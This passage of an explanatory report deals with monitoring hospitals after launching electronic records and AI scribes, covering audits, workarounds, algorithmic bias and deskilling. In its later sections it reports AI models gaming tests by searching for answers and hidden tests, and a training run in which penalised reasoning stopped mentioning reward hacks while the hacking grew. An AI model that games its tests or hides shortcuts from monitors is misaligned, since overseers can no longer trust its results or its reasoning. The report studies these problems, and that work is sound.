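| More complete coding | How often the next doctor finds that a diagnosis is wrong |

Counting repeated messages takes almost no effort, while timing a first dose may need somebody on the ward. Any of these measures is hard to interpret without a baseline from before the launch.

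Adding more measures also adds false alarms. If a hospital watches 20 independent measures and investigates any that worsen by an amount that chance would produce 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in each round. After a few false alarms, managers will learn to ignore the alerts. It is better to choose four or five measures, decide beforehand what change would require action, and check a second batch of data before acting, unless patients may be in danger.

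### Workarounds and complaints

When software stops people from doing something they think matters, they often find a way around it. *A typology of electronic health record workarounds*, a study of seven independent primary care practices, classifies these workarounds by whether they are temporary or routine, whether the practice could eliminate them, and whether they were deliberate or unplanned. The researchers spent about a month in each practice to develop this scheme.

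A routine, deliberate workaround that the practice can't eliminate probably deserves the most attention. It suggests that staff have thought about the problem, still need the missing function, and can't restore it by themselves.

The reason for a workaround matters as much as its type. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, by Blijleven and his colleagues, identifies 15 reasons from about 200 hours of recordings of 47 doctors, nurses and clerks at a Dutch university hospital. Some, such as not knowing how to use a feature, call for training. Others point to something the software left out. Doctors put information in the wrong field because colleagues would notice it there, or wrote on paper during the visit and typed it up later so that they could attend to the patient. One doctor could not enter a dose of 3.75 mg because the system offered only 2.5 mg or 5 mg.

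Workarounds can last for years. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, found 11 still in use in one department of a Dutch hospital more than two years after it installed its system. For example, some doctors recorded a visit as started before the patient arrived, because they couldn't otherwise order blood tests in advance. This saved the doctor time, but it also started the billing process, so a patient who never turned up could get an invoice. Doctors in Pittsburgh had also lost the ability to order ahead, with much worse consequences.

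As this case shows, a workaround can help the person who uses it and cause trouble for someone else. A hospital that simply bans it will lose the benefit and may not find out what was missing. It would do better to ask what the workaround is for, provide that function safely, and then see whether people stop using the workaround.

Looking for workarounds takes a few days of observation, and staff may hide them if they expect punishment. Complaints are easier to collect but less reliable. Blijleven and colleagues point out that people who have found a way around a problem often don't report it, so the number of complaints can fall while the problem remains. A manager could instead ask at each ward meeting what people still write on paper.

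With AI, the equivalent may be staff using tools the hospital hasn't approved. CHAI, a coalition that includes health systems and technology companies, lists this "shadow AI" among the recurring problems with AI scribes. A doctor who pastes a draft note into another chatbot to shorten it risks the patient's privacy, but she also shows the hospital that the approved tool's notes are too long for her.

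### Outages and planned withdrawal

Switching a system off shows what people can still do without it. Hospitals already rehearse for outages so that care can continue. They could also use these rehearsals to check whether doctors can still write a clear assessment themselves, or whether nurses know whom to ask when the information isn't on the screen.

A real outage is a poor test of lost skill because staff can't read old results and everyone is in a hurry, so care may be slow for other reasons. Sending someone to watch is still worthwhile. If doctors return to the nurses' station and nurses find the conversations useful, the hospital has learned something about what the system replaced.

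Planned withdrawal of the AI scribe gives clearer answers. Every few months, a clinic could randomly choose a morning for each doctor to work without her scribe. Someone who doesn't know which notes are which could then compare her reasoning in that morning's notes with her reasoning from before she had the scribe. The clinic could also ask her about the patients a week later. Since scribes save about 15 minutes per eight hours of appointments, a four-hour session without one should add about eight minutes of writing.

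Poor results on the first morning might only mean that the doctor is out of practice, so the clinic should repeat the test before concluding that she has lost a skill. It should also compare her with doctors who never had a scribe, in case notes have changed for other reasons. A good result shows only that she can still explain her reasoning, not that she does so on ordinary days.

Some functions are too dangerous to withdraw. A hospital shouldn't switch off allergy warnings to find out whether doctors still ask about allergies, but it could test the doctors on invented patients. A hospital can also decide that a skill isn't worth keeping, such as finding lost films, which few radiologists still need to be good at.

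### When the checks stop working

People can only monitor what they have thought of. A hospital that has never considered what patients overhear during a ward round won't measure it, so its charts won't show a decline. Open-ended observation helps a little. The hospital could invite a nurse from elsewhere to follow a ward for a day without a checklist and describe what surprised her, since the ward's own staff may have stopped noticing such things.

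Measures also become less informative when people know they will be judged by them. Tawfik and colleagues warn that people are more likely to game a measure once managers use it to make decisions. Suppose doctors learn that auditors always check ear examinations. They might delete the ear examination from their templates, which would make the notes more accurate, or they might look in every patient's ears, which would waste part of the visit. In either case, the auditors would find that records of ear examinations had become more accurate, but they would learn little about the rest of the note.

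Changing the checks makes them harder to game. If a hospital has six possible audits and draws two at random each quarter, each has about an 80% chance of coming up within a year, but nobody can prepare for a particular one. Irregular checks produce poor trend data, however, so a sensible compromise is to keep the paired trends and a few balancing measures the same from year to year and vary the observations. Keeping individual audit results out of decisions about pay and promotion should also reduce the incentive to game them.

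The people who control the data often benefit from the drift. A billing department may run the coding reports, and a vendor may supply the only dashboard of its scribe's performance. Drift can go unnoticed even if both are honest, because a team that has met its revenue target has little reason to ask whether the patients were really sicker.

The hospital's quality and safety staff are better placed to run the tests, provided that they report to the board and their own budget doesn't depend on the results. They should draw the sample themselves and set the rules for judging the charts before opening them. Hospitals and insurers have opposite interests in billing, so they could agree on outside reviewers for it. Hospitals could also audit each other, though two hospitals with the same payment rules may miss the same problems. The contract with the vendor should give the hospital access to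 the logs, drafts and recordings it needs.

### What the guidance asks for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with CHAI. They ask hospitals to test AI tools regularly, compare their outputs with known values, assess relevant outcomes, and report errors to managers and vendors. The guidance covers tools for documentation and coding as well as diagnosis.

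Tools that inform decisions about patients need more frequent checks than those that "simply help" with documentation or administration, which "can be checked periodically". This rule works better for sudden errors that injure someone than for drift, because documentation and coding tools can gradually change what a hospital records and earns without any single serious mistake.

The guidance also lets hospitals rely on vendors' dashboards for some monitoring. A dashboard may show that a scribe's notes are accurate, but it is unlikely to show that doctors have stopped explaining their reasoning. Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to confidentially report AI-related safety events to an independent body. That body could spot patterns across hospitals, but drift may never produce an event that anyone would think to report.

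Later guidance covers more of what happens after launch. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, wants hospitals to define who is accountable for a clinical AI tool's risks for as long as they use it, and consider how the tool fits into people's work. CHAI's playbook for AI scribes recommends 42 practices and warns that systems can drift when vendors quietly update them. A hospital could repeat a small concordance audit after every major update. In an interview about its governance playbooks, CHAI also says feedback from frontline staff should influence whether a hospital keeps a tool.

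In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). Its standards include monitoring safety and effectiveness, but the program doesn't certify individual AI products, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has a process for checking its tools, but not that its AI scribe records everything important.

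Practice seems to lag behind the guidance. In a commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, the researcher H. Estiri (2026) writes that few institutions can say what level of performance would make them reassess an AI system. He recommends that hospitals decide before deployment what would make them stop using it. His claim about institutions is an expert's impression, not a survey finding, but hospital leaders at a series of panels covered by Digital Health Insights agreed that they handle launches well and maintenance badly. They thought AI scribes were an exception because these now get decent quality checks.

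Many hospitals may not know which tools to watch. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of American health systems had an AI committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI running in their clinics. The others may keep a list by hand, but that list would soon go out of date if vendors added AI features to software the hospital already owns.

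## Does the lesson hold for other work given to AI?

Most of the lesson carries over, but AI changes who does the optimising. With electronic records, doctors, managers and insurers responded to a measure, and over several years this made notes longer and diagnoses more numerous. An AI system can optimise for a measure itself, so the loss may come sooner and reach more people, though it may also be easier to put right.

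### Software that pursues the measure

People soften the effects of a bad measure by doing work it doesn't reward. Doctors answered patients' messages in the evening without pay, and a conscientious doctor could write a clear note whatever the billing rules rewarded. Nothing comparable leads software trained on a single score to do unrewarded work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the optimiser maximises only its proxy, therefore describes such software better than it describes a clinic.

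The contrast is only partial, because language models learn a lot of useful behaviour from human writing without anyone specifying it. But every copy of a model has the same gaps. In a hospital with 200 doctors, a few will probably work around any given omission. If one AI product does the same work, possibly none of its copies will work around it.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme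 if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but the developers built the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is easy to obtain from insurance claims and generally rises with illness, but it also depends on whether a sick person gets treatment. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

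The averages for the whole sample suggest how this happened. Black patients cost slightly more per year than White patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540), but they also had more chronic illnesses (1.90 compared with 1.20). Average spending per chronic illness was therefore about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. This measure is crude, since much of the spending had nothing to do with chronic illness, but the difference is large.

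The gap in health between Black and White patients may have been wider than the study found. Obermeyer and colleagues measured health partly by counting diagnoses in the electronic record, and someone who rarely sees a doctor has few diagnoses recorded. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, though more emergency visits.

The omitted attribute here was need that never turned into spending. This result could arise without anyone wanting it and without the software malfunctioning. A fairly simple correction, changing what the algorithm predicted so that it no longer relied on cost alone, cut the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. By comparison, doctors' notes barely changed when Medicare stopped paying for their length.

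But someone had to find the problem first, and Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs and predictions. Health systems and insurers were applying such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

### What doctors can do without the AI

AI can also affect the people who work with it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used this software performed without it.

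Federal Practitioner reports that four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then chose at random which colonoscopies would use it, so doctors still did some unaided. In the three months before the change, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies, compared with 22.4% of 648 unaided ones in the three months after. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

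Other explanations are harder to rule out. Because the choice was random, doctors couldn't save the software for difficult patients, but the patients before and after the change may still have differed. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter, and the study had no centres without AI for comparison. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through reliance on a tool.

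A Norwegian trial later had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

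| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two did about the same. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes the Polish study's estimate of 0.69. However, the Polish estimate is imprecise and covers only adenomas, not all polyps. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker because some of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

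Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. A fading effect would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost skill. According to Scientific American, Budzyń and colleagues think doctors may become less motivated and less focused without the AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

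A temporary effect would still matter to a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the software failed. AI may affect trainees differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better afterwards, but the study included only six doctors.

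If anything was lost in Poland, it was a by-product of the old way of working, like those that disappeared with X-ray film. Searching the whole screen unaided may have kept the doctors alert, and Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on. The centres could detect the fall only because they still did some colonoscopies without AI.

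### A penalty on the wrong thing

Many AI models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and developers read it to find out how a model got its result. They look for problems such as *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the written reasoning.

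According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But the hacking didn't decline. Features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

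If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small and not part of any released model, so it doesn't show how Google's products behave. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. Few of the hospital studies had such a good comparison.

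Emergency doctors documented examinations they hadn't done, because payment depended on the note. Google's model, penalised according to what it wrote in its reasoning, left out shortcuts it had taken. In both cases the text became less useful as evidence when it affected the reward. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A hospital that scored an AI tool on its explanations could likewise get more reassuring explanations without better decisions.

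### Passing the tests

Outside medicine, software development is a good place to look for the same problem, because developers already check code with automated tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the programming task, but it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the solution or whether the next programmer can maintain it.

AI coding models often train on tasks from real software projects, where they earn a reward if their code passes the tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave such models unfamiliar problems in an environment where the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model searched for it anyway. Some looked through the project's history for the official fix, some inspected the database that stores that history, and some searched the computer's files for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that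 the models had learned to do this in training environments that did leak the answer.

A human programmer would search the project's history too, and reusing an existing fix is often the right thing to do. It counts as cheating here because the exercise was meant to test whether a model could work out the answer. Gui's results show that a model can learn to try to pass a test in ways its developers didn't intend, without a manager or insurer pushing it to do so. Because Gui tested models rather than companies, the results don't show that software gets worse when a firm reorganises its work around AI.

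Models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. In the security company Gray Swan's ranking of 20 models, rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An organisation can therefore avoid much of this problem by choosing its model carefully.

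But preventing models from cheating doesn't solve the problem of omissions. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost, as its developers had designed it to.

### Where AI could do better

Language models can read sentences, and AI scribes already work from ordinary conversation, so organisations may be able to give work to AI without first converting it into codes. That would remove one of the main causes of loss in the move from paper. Software could now warn a prescriber about an allergy mentioned only in a note, or search ten years of notes for the reason a colleague stopped a drug.

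Instructions to a language model are also quick to change. A clinic that notices its notes no longer include the doctor's reasoning could add a sentence to the AI scribe's instructions the same afternoon. Medicare, by contrast, counted items in notes for 25 years before it stopped.

Quick revision only helps if somebody notices what is missing, and automated checks may not detect it. Yan and Cheng point out that developers of image generators often evaluate the results with automated scores that may share the assumptions of the goals the developers optimised. Results can then improve on both the goals and the scores without benefiting users. A hospital could make the same mistake by using one language model to grade another's notes, if neither model has information about what the patient left unsaid.

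### Is American billing a special case?

At a conference in September 2022, David Chan of Stanford asked whether research on electronic records had already answered many of the questions about AI in health care. Adjerid (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 2*, largely agrees that the lessons will apply to AI. He argues that the benefits of both technologies depend on whether clinicians use them well, incentives are aligned, and organisations rework their processes.

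Adjerid still thinks the most original research will be about what makes AI different. Electronic records mostly gave fixed outputs, such as a warning that two drugs interact, whereas AI gives probabilities. AI is also used in diagnosis, which doctors see as central to their job, so they may reject some of its advice. Adjerid's comment is a two-page opinion from a conference held before AI scribes were common. Research on electronic records also doesn't cover questions that nobody asked at the time.

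American billing may have caused most of the trouble with electronic records, which is one reason to doubt that the lessons apply widely. If billing was the main cause, a country that doesn't pay by the diagnosis, or an industry with no insurers, has much less to fear from AI.

This argument is strong for coding intensity, fairly strong for note length, and weak for the practices that disappeared as by-products. The Baltimore radiologists lost many of their visitors even though the Veterans Health Administration depends little on billing. British general practitioners found that a computer record disrupted the way they read one another's notes. The possible loss of attention during colonoscopies occurred in Poland, and Google's training run involved no billing.

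Organisations without American billing can still shape their work around other scores. A software firm might promote engineers by the number of tasks their AI agents complete, or a call centre might pay its AI supplier for each conversation that ends without a complaint. A Swedish clinic that pays nobody by the diagnosis can worry less about inflated codes, but it should still have its doctors do some work without AI so that it can tell whether they are missing more.
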